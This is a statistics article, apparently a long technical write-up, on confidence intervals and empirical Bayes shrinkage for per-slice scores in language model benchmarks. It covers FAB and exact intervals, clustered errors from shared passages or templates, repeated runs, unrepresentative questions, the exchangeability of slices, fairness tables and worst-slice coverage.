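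The search has a flaw near 0% and 100%. Scores can't fall outside those limits, so the part of a range beyond them seems to carry no penalty, and the program favours splits that push ranges past the limits. Lei and Si correct this with an "all-in" penalty. Any range that crosses a limit gets a penalty of 1 plus the overshoot, which is at least as large as the penalty for any range inside the limits.

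Lei and Si tested the method with 100 pass/fail outcomes and a prior centred on 50%. Without the penalty, the FAB Wilson interval could be very wide. For 10 passes out of 100, it ran from 6.1% to 41.9%, compared with 5.5% to 17.4% for the ordinary Wilson interval. With the penalty, it was much shorter and had better coverage near 0% and 100%. Lei and Si judged the penalized version the best compromise of those they tried.

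The change in coverage depends on which scores have intervals that contain the true mean. Suppose the true mean is 5%. The ordinary Wald interval contains it when the model gets 3 to 11 passes, which has a probability of 88%. The FAB Wald interval without the penalty contains it for 1 to 9 passes. Coverage rises to 97% because 1 and 2 passes are fairly likely, while 10 and 11 are unlikely. The ordinary Wilson interval also contains 5% for 1 to 9 passes, so an evaluator could get the same improvement without a prior.

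In the normal case, FAB intervals are narrower than direct ones on average, but here they tend to be wider. Lei and Si say that the ranges they use to choose the split are too wide. For the Wilson version, those ranges depend on how much true means vary under the prior, which is about 21 points in this simulation. The final interval depends on the score's sampling error, which is at most 5 points. The program therefore optimises the split for ranges at least four times as wide as those relevant to the final interval.

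A second simulation imitated COVID-19 testing in 30 ZIP codes, averaging about 95 tests each. The FAB Wilson interval had median coverage above 95%, but on average it was 1.75 times as wide as the posterior interval, compared with 1.71 times for the ordinary Wilson interval. Two ZIP codes still had too little coverage. Lei and Si built each ZIP code's prior from a model fitted to all the data, including that ZIP code's own results, but the proof of constant coverage requires leaving those results out.

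FAB did not fix the Wald interval when applied to data from real counties. In a county with no positive results in 55 tests, the Wald and FAB Wald intervals both had zero width, while the Wilson and FAB Wilson intervals both ran from 0% to 6.5%. On this evidence, FAB offers a benchmark evaluator little improvement over the ordinary Wilson interval.

An exact version looks more promising. Let y be the observed number of passes, Y the number in a fresh draw of questions, α the 5% error, and w(θ) the share of it that the test of θ spends on low scores. Keep θ if

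Pr(Y ≤ y | θ) > α × w(θ) and Pr(Y ≥ y | θ) > α × (1 − w(θ)).

If θ is the true mean, the first condition fails with probability at most α × w(θ) and the second with probability at most α × (1 − w(θ)). The interval therefore misses the true mean at most 5% of the time, whatever that mean is, as long as w comes from the other slices. Splitting the error evenly gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. Puza and O'Neill's *Generalised Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals for the binomial proportion* develops a family of such intervals, using "tail functions" to divide the error.

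Suppose a model passes 10 of the 16 questions in a slice, the pool mean is 80% and the between-slice spread is 5 points. With the same split as in the normal case, the exact FAB interval is 39.1% to 82.2%, which is 13% narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval of 35.4% to 84.8%. The ordinary Wilson interval, 38.6% to 81.5%, is about as narrow but doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. The normal formula for w isn't quite the best choice for binomial data, but it only makes the FAB intervals wider than necessary, and the coverage guarantee still holds. For small pass/fail slices, the exact FAB interval seems the best way to use the other slices and still guarantee at least 95% coverage.

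### Questions that share a source

Binomial probabilities assume that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and other benchmarks contain many variants of one template. A model that misreads a passage may fail all the questions about it.

When questions come in groups of m, the variance of a slice's score is larger than for independent questions by a factor known as the *design effect*,

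1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 64 questions in a slice of the running example are four questions on each of 16 passages, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, the slice is worth about 26 independent questions, and its standard error is 7.9 points instead of 5. The usual interval of plus or minus 9.8 points then has 78% coverage.

The mistake also affects the shrinkage. If every slice has this structure, the observed scores have a variance of 87.5, of which 25 is real variation between slices and 62.5 is noise. An evaluator who subtracts only 25 for noise gets a between-slice spread of 7.9 points instead of 5, and a shrinkage weight of 0.71 instead of 0.29, so the scores shrink too little.

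Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the slice's own results. The formula is

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same group. Up to a tiny correction, this is the same as adding up each group's deviations, squaring the totals, summing them and dividing by n².

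Suppose the model gets all four questions right on 11 passages, three right on 1 passage, two right on 2 passages, one right on 1 passage, and none right on the last passage. That makes 52 out of 64, or 3.25 per passage. The squared deviations of the passage totals from 3.25 add up to 25, so the clustered standard error is (√25)/64, or 7.8 points. The ordinary formula gives 4.9. With only 16 passages, the multiplier should also rise from 1.96 to 2.13, so the interval is plus or minus 16.7 points.

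Miller reports standard errors with and without clustering for real evaluations of Anthropic models. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which contains 250 arithmetic problems translated into several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on the reading test RACE-H. The size of the correction varies too much between benchmarks for an evaluator to assume it in advance.

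### When there are too few groups

Clustered standard errors require enough groups to estimate how much the groups vary. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows what happens with too few. The experiment tested a small mathematics model on 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one problem from each, but 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each.

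Ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates did better, with 85% coverage for ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories had 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two repositories. When all the tasks came from one repository, coverage was zero because there was no other repository to resample.

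Qiu's fix is to estimate ρ from other data and multiply the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For the templates, ρ was 0.74 and each template had ten variants, so the multiplier was √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. This raised the ordinary standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The method failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage for pass@16 was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

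The repository results show why ρ has to be measured. The repository explained only about 3% of the variance in results for a typical system, even though tasks from one repository look related. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

In a benchmark with 40 slices, an evaluator can use the other 39 as outside data to estimate ρ for a given slice, much as FAB uses them to form the prior. The estimate should compare questions *within* each slice. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Qiu found a ρ of 0.40 when grouping questions by combination of subject and difficulty. The apparent clustering disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

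Groups can also extend across slices. In MGSM, the Bengali and Swahili slices contain the same problems, so an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores. This violates the FAB proof's requirement that the other slices' scores be independent of the slice's own. No matter how the split between the two tails depends on the slice's own score, a test rejects the true mean for at most the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of scores, so coverage can't fall below 90% if the standard error is right. An evaluator can restore the full guarantee by forming the prior from an earlier benchmark with different questions.

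### Similar prompts without labels

Passages and templates are labeled, but test writers also produce many near-copies without labeling them. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for these by converting prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. All 15 benchmarks or categories they examined showed some clustering, including single subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU and categories of harmful requests from HarmBench.

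They then fitted a Bayesian model that groups similar prompts, treats the number of groups as unknown, and assumes every prompt in a group has the same chance of success. On four sets of attacks from the security-testing tool Garak, treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, a slice of 64 questions would give as much information as 11 independent ones, and its standard error would rise from 5 points to about 12. This is a pessimistic reading, because prompts with similar wording can differ in difficulty.

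The corrected intervals in the study are often narrower than the ordinary ones, even though the effective sample is smaller. For one attack set on Mamba-2.8B, the ordinary estimate was 31% (interval 22% to 40%), and the corrected estimate was 26% (24% to 28%). The statistical model behind the correction gives every group equal weight and treats the groups in the benchmark as the only ones that exist. With 25 runs of every prompt, it can estimate the average over those groups very precisely, but it doesn't allow for the different groups that another test writer might have produced. To get an interval that covers a slice's true mean, an evaluator could compute a clustered standard error using the groups that Llewellyn and colleagues find.

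### Repeated runs of the same question

Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so evaluators often run each question several times. Extra runs reduce the randomness in the answers but not the luck in which questions the slice contains. In Miller's notation, the variance of a score from n questions with K runs each is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

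If the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run cuts the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example runs each of the 64 questions ten times, and half the variance lies between questions. The correct standard error is 3.7 points. Treating the 640 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval with only 60% coverage. The easy fix is to average each question's ten runs and treat the 64 averages as the data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, handles repeated runs by computing clustered standard errors.

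Some methods deliberately estimate a model's average success probability on a fixed set of questions rather than on the whole topic. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Bayesian interval, using up to 80 runs per question on mathematics competitions. In the running example, 80 runs would give an interval of about plus or minus 0.8 points for those 64 questions, but plus or minus 7.0 points for new questions from the same source. The narrow interval is fine for ranking models on one particular exam, but in a table of slices, readers will almost certainly assume it applies to the whole topic.

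### Questions that don't represent the group

A confidence interval's coverage applies to the mean score over the unseen population that the questions came from, which Miller calls a "super-population". A slice labelled "Yoruba" might contain exam questions translated from English, while people who use the model in Yoruba ask mostly about other things. An interval with exactly 95% coverage for translated exam questions can still miss the model's mean score on the questions those people ask.

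Suppose the slice has 48 easy questions, on which the model's true mean is 85%, and 16 hard ones, on which it is 65%. The slice's true mean is 80%. If half of what users ask is hard, the relevant figure is 75%. With 64 questions, the interval contains that figure about 83% of the time. Because more data narrows the interval around 80%, this falls to 48% with 256 questions in the same proportions and to 2% with 1,024.

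Reweighting can correct this if the evaluator knows the mix of questions in actual use. Giving easy and hard questions equal total weight moves the estimate to 75% on average, but the standard error rises to 6.5 points because the estimate now depends heavily on 16 questions. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, choosing repositories with equal probability made scores 3 to 4 points too low on average, and reweighting by task difficulty removed most of the error.

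Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows how the questions were selected. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study this problem for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person earns over $50,000. They draw causal diagrams relating the inputs, the outcome and group membership, with a node for whether a case gets into the data. They conclude that when the data are unrepresentative, comparing groups can be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about the selection.

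If the selection depends only on the inputs or only on the group, the best possible predictor for each group in the selected data is also the best for the full population. If it depends on the outcome, the predicted probabilities are wrong for the full population. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, they are wrong in different ways for different groups, and the selected data alone aren't enough to detect this.

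Something similar happens in benchmarks, where test writers often drop questions that existing models answer correctly or build attack prompts around known weaknesses. The chance that a question gets into the slice then depends on how models perform on it, and weighting by topic or apparent difficulty won't correct for this. If the writers filtered more heavily in English than in Yoruba, the English slice would be harder, and the gap between the two scores would partly reflect the filtering.

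Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a group's score differs because its mix of cases differs. The evaluator reweights the whole dataset so that some characteristic, such as the inputs, has the same distribution as in the group, then compares the reweighted overall score with the group's score. If the two agree, the difference in mix explains the group's result. On US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting public health insurance. A model that fits the data badly can also pass this check, so passing doesn't show that the model serves the group well.

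A benchmark's publisher can easily reveal the problem by reporting where each slice's questions came from, how the writers filtered them, and how many separate passages or templates they include. Without those facts, a reader can't tell which population a 95% interval applies to.

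## Deciding which slices can share one model

Shrunken scores, posterior intervals and FAB intervals all use the scores of other slices, so an evaluator has to decide which slices to pool. A poor choice makes shrunken scores less accurate and can greatly reduce a posterior interval's coverage for an unusual slice. FAB intervals keep their coverage and only get wider, as long as the slices share no questions.

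### What exchangeability requires

Slices are exchangeable if relabeling them leaves the joint distribution of their true means θ₁, …, θₙ unchanged. Every true mean then has the same expected value and the same uncertainty around it, and every pair of true means has the same correlation.

Slices can be exchangeable without being alike, because the condition concerns what the evaluator knows beforehand. An evaluator may expect a model to fail badly on two of 40 topics and still treat the topics as exchangeable, provided nothing suggests which two. Kline (2026), in *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM*, applies exchangeability to errors in economic models and considers it reasonable when the quantities have the same units and basic form, and nobody knows in advance which ones are likely to be off.

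A theorem by de Finetti connects exchangeability to shrinkage. If the list of slices could go on forever and stay exchangeable, the true means behave as if someone had picked a distribution g at random and then drawn every true mean independently from it:

p(θ₁, …, θₙ) = ∫ g(θ₁) × … × g(θₙ) dμ(g),

where μ describes the uncertainty about g. Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2026), in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*, point out that empirical Bayes methods use this same structure but replace the average over g with a single estimate of it. The theorem doesn't make g normal. That is a separate assumption, and it can fail even when exchangeability holds.

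Evaluators usually know something about their slices, such as the language or the question format. They can then assume *conditional exchangeability*, which means treating slices as exchangeable only if they share the same known characteristics. In a regression, each slice's true mean is a prediction from those characteristics plus a remainder, and only the remainders have to be exchangeable.

*Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for drug trials that borrow patients from outside sources. Those patients may differ from the trial's own in measured characteristics such as tumor size, or have different outcomes even when those characteristics match. Similarly, a Yoruba slice may score low because its questions are harder, or because the model does worse in Yoruba on equally hard questions. A predictor for difficulty accounts only for the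 harder questions, so any language effect stays in the remainder. If the evaluator expected that effect beforehand, the remainders aren't exchangeable either.

### Three poor pools

In the first example, a benchmark has 99 slices with a true mean of 80% and one with a true mean of 60%, and every score has a standard error of 5 points. The pool mean is 79.8% and the between-slice spread is 2 points, nearly all of it due to the outlier. The shrinkage weight is therefore 0.14. Shrinking cuts the average squared error from 25 to less than 4, but the outlier's shrunken score averages 77%, and its typical error rises from 5 points to 17.

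The posterior intervals, computed with the true spread, cover the 99 ordinary slices almost every time and the outlier almost never. Their average coverage is 99%, so a test of average coverage would find nothing wrong. (An estimated spread adds another problem. It comes out at zero in about one run in six, and the simple formula then shrinks every interval to a single point.)

The FAB interval for the outlier still has 95% coverage, but it is very wide. If the outlier scores 60%, its FAB interval runs from about 52% to nearly 80%, compared with 50.2% to 69.8% for the direct interval. With the heavy-tailed horseshoe prior, the FAB interval's upper end would be about 74%.

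If nobody could have guessed which slice would be the outlier, these slices are exchangeable and the mistake is assuming a normal distribution. The next example does violate exchangeability, because the evaluator could have seen beforehand that some slices were harder. A benchmark mixes 30 slices of easy tasks, all with a true mean of 90%, and ten slices of hard tasks, all with a true mean of 60%. The pool mean is 82.5%, which is not the true mean of any slice. The spread is 13 points, so each slice's own score gets a shrinkage weight of 0.87 and the scores hardly move.

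This limits the effect on coverage, which is 92% for the hard slices' posterior intervals and 96% for the easy ones'. The main drawback is that the scores are noisier than they need to be. Pooling the two kinds of task separately could have shrunk each score almost all the way to the average for its kind, which would have removed most of the noise.

The last example is a multilingual benchmark in which less common languages have fewer questions and lower scores. One language has 16 questions and a true mean of 65%, so its standard error is about 10 points. The fitted model has a pool mean of 80% and a spread of 5 points, which gives a shrinkage weight of 0.2 and an average shrunken score of 77%. The posterior interval of plus or minus 8.8 points contains the true mean only 5% of the time.

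The table compares the affected slices. Its last column gives the FAB interval when the slice happens to score exactly its true mean.

| Affected slice | Average shrunken score | Typical error, raw | Typical error, shrunken | Posterior coverage | FAB interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier at 60% | 77% | 5 points | 17 points | almost 0% | 52% to almost 80% |
| Hard tasks at 60% | 63% | 5 points | 5.2 points | 92% | 52% to 72% |
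| Small language at 65% | 77% | 10 points | 12 points | 5% | 49% to 82% |

For the small language, shrinking increases the typical error only slightly. The posterior interval does far more harm, because it is narrow and in the wrong place. The FAB interval is about twice as wide as the posterior interval but still 16% narrower than the direct interval.

### When the number of questions predicts the score

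The language example shows a common problem. Small slices shrink the most, so a wrong pool mean distorts their estimates the most. When size and score are related, the pool mean is wrong in the same direction for all the small slices. Weighting slices by precision makes this worse because the large slices then dominate the pool mean.

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) studies this problem using estimates of how likely children from poor families in each US Census tract are to earn high incomes. Tracts with few low-income families have noisy estimates, and poor children tend to do well there, so the usual method shrinks these tracts' estimates toward an average that is too low. For a few of the 15 measures of success, choosing the best tracts by their shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones.

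Chen's remedy, called CLOSE, lets both the pool mean and the spread depend on the standard error. In its simplest version, the shrunken score is

m(SE) + s²(SE) / (s²(SE) + SE²) × (score − m(SE)),

where m(SE) is the average score of slices with a similar standard error, and s²(SE) is the variance of their scores minus SE². The version that Chen prefers also estimates the shape of the distribution instead of assuming that it is normal. In simulations based on the Census data, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for every measure. The usual method averaged 70% and fell as low as 40%.

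Suppose this method predicts 68% for a language slice with 16 questions, again with a spread of 5 points. The slice with a true mean of 65% is only 3 points from its prediction. Its shrunken score averages 67.4%, and the coverage of its posterior interval rises from 5% to more than 99%.

Chen argues that the standard error deserves more care than other predictors, because ignoring a relationship between it and the true mean can make shrunken scores less accurate than raw ones. Leaving out an ordinary predictor, such as topic, loses some accuracy, but shrunken scores can still be expected to beat raw ones on average.

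A benchmark with 40 slices has too little data to fit the flexible curves that suit thousands of Census tracts. It can probably support at most a straight line in the logarithm of the number of questions. This is Fay and Herriot's regression with slice size as a predictor. Xie extends nonparametric intervals in the same direction but leaves most of the theory for later.

With pass/fail questions, the standard error depends on the true mean even when all slices are the same size. If an evaluator computed a separate standard error for each slice in the running example, a slice at 60% would get a shrinkage weight of 0.4 and one at 95% would get 0.77, so the weaker slice would move much further toward the pool mean. Using a pooled standard error avoids this, as does modeling the log-odds directly from counts of right and wrong answers.

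Slice size is a safe predictor only if the evaluator fixed it in advance. Some testing programs, including the one Pilditch describes, stop when a result is precise enough, so the number of runs depends on the results. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, show that CLOSE then uses the same data twice and shrinks too little. They prove that fitting one prior by maximum likelihood, as if the sizes had been fixed, still works. But stopping rules can also make an average score biased and its distribution non-normal, so the coverage guarantee for direct and FAB intervals may not hold.

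### Task and topic slices

Kline warns that quantities may need rescaling before anyone can treat them as exchangeable. This applies to benchmarks that mix question formats, because random guessing scores about 25% on four-option multiple choice and about 0% on free-answer questions. Pooling the raw scores would treat this difference as a difference in ability.

A simple correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by the remaining range. A score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (40 − 25)/75, or 20%. The standard error must also be divided by 0.75, so it grows by a third. The correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but models can often rule out some options. Adding a predictor for question format instead requires no theory of guessing.

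A different problem arises when a strong model's true means cluster just below 100% on most topics, with a tail of weaker topics below them. A normal distribution fits this pattern badly and puts some of its probability above 100%. The log-odds scale removes the limit and usually makes the distribution more symmetrical, but it also magnifies small differences between nearly perfect slices. For example, the change from 98% to 99% is about as large in log-odds as the change from 50% to 67%.

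If a lenient language model grades half the slices and strict human experts grade the rest, the estimated spread between slices includes the difference between the graders. Shrinkage would then pull the strictly graded scores up and the leniently graded ones down, making them more similar without adding information about the model being tested.

A reasonable pool of task slices uses one scoring scale and one kind of grader, and excludes topics that the evaluator already expects to be unusually hard. If a benchmark's slices don't meet these conditions, the model needs predictors that account for the differences, or the slices need separate pools.

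### Demographic slices

Exchangeability is harder to defend for demographic groups, because evaluators often have good evidence about which groups a system serves badly. If several earlier speech recognizers made more errors for one group of speakers, it is unreasonable to treat that group as interchangeable with the others in the next evaluation. The evaluator can include the earlier results as a predictor. An indicator for that one group also works, but then the group's estimate depends only on its own data and is not shrunk.

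A predictor can also unfairly lower a slice's score. Suppose the prediction for small language slices is 68%, and the model scores 80% in one of them. With a shrinkage weight of 0.2 on the observed score, the shrunken score is 70.4%. If the model really is good at that language, the report understates its performance because of its scores in other languages.

Demographic groups also overlap. In the diabetes data of Herlihy and colleagues, the 2,689 women include the 620 women over 80. If individual results all have the same variance, the sampling errors of these two slices have a correlation of √(620/2689), or 0.48. A model that treats the slices as independent counts the same patients twice. For a FAB interval, the overlap removes the full coverage guarantee, because the slice's own data help form its prior.

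The easiest solution is to divide the data into groups that don't overlap, such as women over 80 and women aged 80 or under, and fit the model to those. The evaluator can then combine these estimates to get one for any larger group. The prior for a group's FAB interval should come only from groups that share no items with it.

A more philosophical objection is also that some groups aren't a random sample from a larger population. The languages in a benchmark might pass for a sample of the world's languages, but nobody draws two sexes or four age bands at random. Average coverage over the groups in the table still makes sense in such cases, but coverage over a population of possible groups is harder to interpret. Wu, Weinstein and Blei partly answer this objection by treating exchangeability as a choice about method rather than a fact about the data. An evaluator who adopts it is choosing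 a rule that ignores the groups' labels and applies the same formula to every group, though the rule still changes the scores of small groups more than those of large ones.

### Evidence from subgroups in clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in more detail, because a drug that works on average may fail in some patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups, formed from ten characteristics such as sex or region. It measured the drug's effect by the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients get worse or die with and without the drug. A ratio below 1 favors the drug.

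In one scenario, the drug worked well overall but had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients. Direct intervals had 95% coverage for this subgroup. Intervals from shrinkage models that handled one characteristic at a time had 82% to 93% coverage, depending on the prior, and those from models that pooled all 25 subgroups had 73% to 81%. Yet every shrinkage method averaged between 94% and 96% across the 25 subgroups. These results closely match the theory, which predicts good coverage on average but poor coverage where the drug failed.

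Pooling all the characteristics provides more data for estimating the spread, but it requires the stronger assumption that differences between regions are exchangeable with differences between sexes. In the simulations, the pooled models tended to have smaller errors overall but more bias and worse coverage for unusual subgroups. An evaluator can likewise fit one model to all slices or separate models for languages, topics and formats. The separate models look safer for published intervals on single slices.

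Shrinkage more often identified the subgroup where the drug failed. That subgroup had the worst estimate in 63% to 67% of the simulated trials with shrinkage, compared with 51% without it. With direct estimates, a small subgroup more often ranked last by chance.

A second simulation had 15 subgroups, one of which benefited far less than the others. The direct estimates identified it 70% of the time, the separate shrinkage models 77% to 79%, and the pooled models about 90%. The separate models reached 87% to 89% when they also adjusted for the other patient characteristics, so most of the pooled models' advantage came from that adjustment rather than from pooling.

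The same study reanalyzed a lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.66 for the whole trial but 1.17 for patients with low-risk disease, which suggests that the new drug harmed them. The direct interval for that subgroup ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so the data were also compatible with a large benefit. Every shrinkage model gave an estimate that indicated a benefit, ranging from 0.68 to 0.89, but it is unknown which estimate is closest to the true hazard ratio.

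### Whether shrinkage hides poor results for disadvantaged groups

The lymphoma result shows why someone might object to shrinking scores in a fairness evaluation. Groups that a system serves badly are often the ones with the least data, so shrinkage changes their scores the most, usually making the problem look smaller. A developer could publish a table in which no group does badly, mainly because the developer collected so few questions from the groups at risk.

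Defenders of shrinkage can reply that raw scores are misleading too. Small slices often score low through bad luck, so a table with many of them will raise false alarms. Good luck can also make a weak slice look better than it is. If a small slice's true mean is 65% and the standard error is 10 points, it will score at least 75% about one time in six. The trial simulations support this reply, since shrinkage made the failing subgroup easier to find.

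However, that subgroup contained 30% of the patients, so its estimate was fairly precise. The result changes when the failing group is small. Suppose the running example has 39 ordinary slices of 64 questions, plus one slice of 16 questions with a true mean of 65%. That slice usually has the lowest true mean. Its raw score ranks last about half the time, but its shrunken score ranks last only about 3% of the time, because the model treats most of the gap between its raw score and the average as sampling noise.

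Which side is right therefore depends on whether the group is exchangeable with the others. If the evaluator had no reason to expect the group to score lower, a low score from 16 questions is probably mostly bad luck. If there was a reason, such as a known shortage of training data in that language, the statistical model should include it, because ignoring it would bias the result in the developer's favor.

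Shrunken scores also hide problems when people read them as a set. *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2026) gives an example from an experiment that measured whether marketing e-mails made customers more likely to visit a website. The shrunken effects were positive for almost every type of customer, but the estimated distribution of true effects suggested that a sizable fraction were negative.

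They require the published estimates to be as spread out as the true values. In the simplest case, with normal distributions and equal standard errors, this means multiplying each score's distance from the pool mean by the square root of the shrinkage weight instead of the weight itself. A slice in the running example that scores 65% then moves to 69.4% rather than 72.5%. The average squared error is 14.6, compared with 12.5 for ordinary shrinkage and 25 for the raw scores. The small increase over ordinary shrinkage is worth accepting because the table no longer makes the model's performance look more even across slices than it is.

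The constrained estimates still pull unusual groups toward the pool mean, so using them doesn't fully resolve the objection. Like any public table, a fairness table needs intervals with constant coverage. Shrunken scores can go beside the raw ones, as the trial study recommends for medical charts, but a shrunken score alone isn't enough to show that a small group is doing well enough.

### Checking the pool

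The most useful check is to plot each slice's standardized residual,

(score − prediction) / √(τ² + squared standard error).

If the model is right, these values should look like draws from a standard normal distribution. In the first example, with 99 slices at 80% and one at 60%, the outlier's residual is typically around −3.7. In a table of 100 slices, a residual that extreme would occur by chance only about one time in 40, so the evaluator should notice it.

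The other two problems are harder to see in the residuals. In the mix of easy and hard tasks, the residuals are typically about 0.5 and −1.6, which is unremarkable because the two kinds of task have inflated the estimated spread. A histogram of the scores would show two separate clumps. The small language with a true mean of 65% typically has a residual of only −1.3. To find that problem, the evaluator has to plot scores against the number of questions and look for a slope. With pass/fail data, plotting scores against standard errors can mislead because the two are related even without this problem.

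A goodness-of-fit test can quantify these impressions. The evaluator draws new true means from the fitted model, adds noise, and repeats this several thousand times to see how often the simulated tables are as odd as the real one. One suitable measure of oddness is skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution. The mix of easy and hard tasks has a skewness of about −0.9, while 95% of tables of 40 normally distributed scores would have a skewness between about −0.7 and 0.7.

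These tests often miss problems in a typical benchmark. In the earlier example, half the slices were widely spoken languages averaging 84% and half were less common ones averaging 76%, yet the scores look almost normally distributed. The mixture lowers their kurtosis by only 0.2, while the standard error of the kurtosis with 40 slices is about 0.7.

The plot against size has similar limits. With 20 slices of 16 questions, 20 slices of 256 and a spread of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between the two group averages is 2.8 points. The evaluator would usually detect a difference of 8 points but often miss one of 4. Passing every test is therefore weak evidence that the slices can share one model, and the evaluator's knowledge of the slices matters more.

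### Repairing the pool

The best remedy is usually to add a predictor for the known difference. In the mix of easy and hard tasks, one regression with an indicator for task type gives each type its own average but still uses all 40 slices to estimate the spread around those averages. Separate pools also allow different spreads, but the estimate of the spread for the hard tasks would then depend on only ten slices. Separate pools make more sense when the slices measure different kinds of things, such as multiple-choice accuracy and essay ratings.

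If the evaluator suspects there are two types of slice but can't tell which slices belong to which, a mixture model can describe them. It estimates an average for each type and the probability that each slice belongs to it. In the same example, a slice that scores 65% almost certainly belongs to the hard type, so the mixture moves its estimate to 60%, while a single normal distribution moves it to 67%. But a slice that scores 75% is equally far from both types' averages. Because three quarters of the slices are easy, the mixture moves its estimate up to 82.5%, even though no slice has a true mean near that value. Mixtures need enough slices to identify the types. For a few isolated outliers, a heavy-tailed prior is simpler.

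Some benchmarks form a grid, with a slice for every combination of language and topic. The Yoruba law slice has more in common with Yoruba medicine and Swahili law than with French history, so the 40 slices aren't exchangeable as a single list. It may still be reasonable to treat the languages as exchangeable, and likewise the topics. Wu, Weinstein and Blei derive priors for such grids. Under these priors, a slice's true mean depends on one random quantity for its row, one for its column, and one for the slice itself. They also derive priors for data with locations or predictors. *SureMap* and structured regression are simpler ways to share information along rows and columns.

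Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) object in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* that these methods still treat one fitted prior as known. The intervals can then be too narrow when there is little data relative to the model's complexity. With eight languages and five topics, a model that adds a language effect to a topic effect is probably complex enough.

The evaluator should choose the pool before seeing the scores. For FAB intervals, a slice's own score must not affect which slices form its prior, so the evaluator shouldn't remove a slice from the pool for scoring badly and then give it a direct interval. The evaluator can still redesign a slice's prior after looking at the other slices' scores, including by testing whether those slices can share one model.

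### Pools with few slices

With few slices, the data can't show whether pooling is justified. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with this problem. The trial tested whether access to language models increased the success rates of 153 people with little laboratory experience on five tasks. Two of the statistical models allowed for differences between participants. One shared information between tasks, and the other estimated each task separately.

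They compared the models by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out when fitting it. The pooled model scored −309.0 and the separate one −310.8 (higher is better), each with a standard error of about 16. The difference is tiny, though it is more certain than those standard errors suggest because the two errors are surely correlated. Leaving out single results also tests pooling rather weakly, because the model is still fitted to everyone else's results on the same task. The models broadly agreed on the overall effect but gave different estimates for individual tasks.

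Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model and used it to predict the effect on a typical new task of this kind. They estimated that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This prediction depends even more on exchangeability than the task estimates do, because it treats the five tasks as a sample from all the tasks the researchers might have chosen.

In the running example, five slices are too few to estimate the spread well. When the true spread is 5 points, the estimate is zero about 26% of the time, and in other runs it can exceed 10 points. Polson and colleagues accept empirical Bayes as an approximation when there are many groups, but warn that its intervals can be badly miscalibrated when there are few groups with noisy data. They recommend a full Bayesian model instead, but with five slices its results will depend heavily on the prior for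 the spread.

FAB intervals keep their coverage even with five slices, but the prior for each slice then depends on only the other four. FAB can narrow intervals by at most 15% on average when the standard error is known, so direct intervals are the sensible default for such a small table. An evaluator who wants narrower intervals would do better to collect more questions.

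## Reporting the worst slices and comparing slices

Direct and FAB intervals keep their coverage for a slice that someone chooses before seeing the scores. For example, a team that plans to launch a model in Yoruba can rely on the Yoruba interval. But most readers of a breakdown look for the lowest score, and the interval for that slice can miss the true mean far more than 5% of the time.

### What happens to the lowest score

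Suppose all 40 slices in the running example have a true mean of 80%. The lowest score still averages about 69%. Its direct interval contains 80% only if the score is at least 70.2%, which requires all 40 scores to be at least 70.2%. Each score has a 97.5% chance of being that high, so the probability that the lowest slice's interval contains its true mean is 0.975⁴⁰, or 36%.

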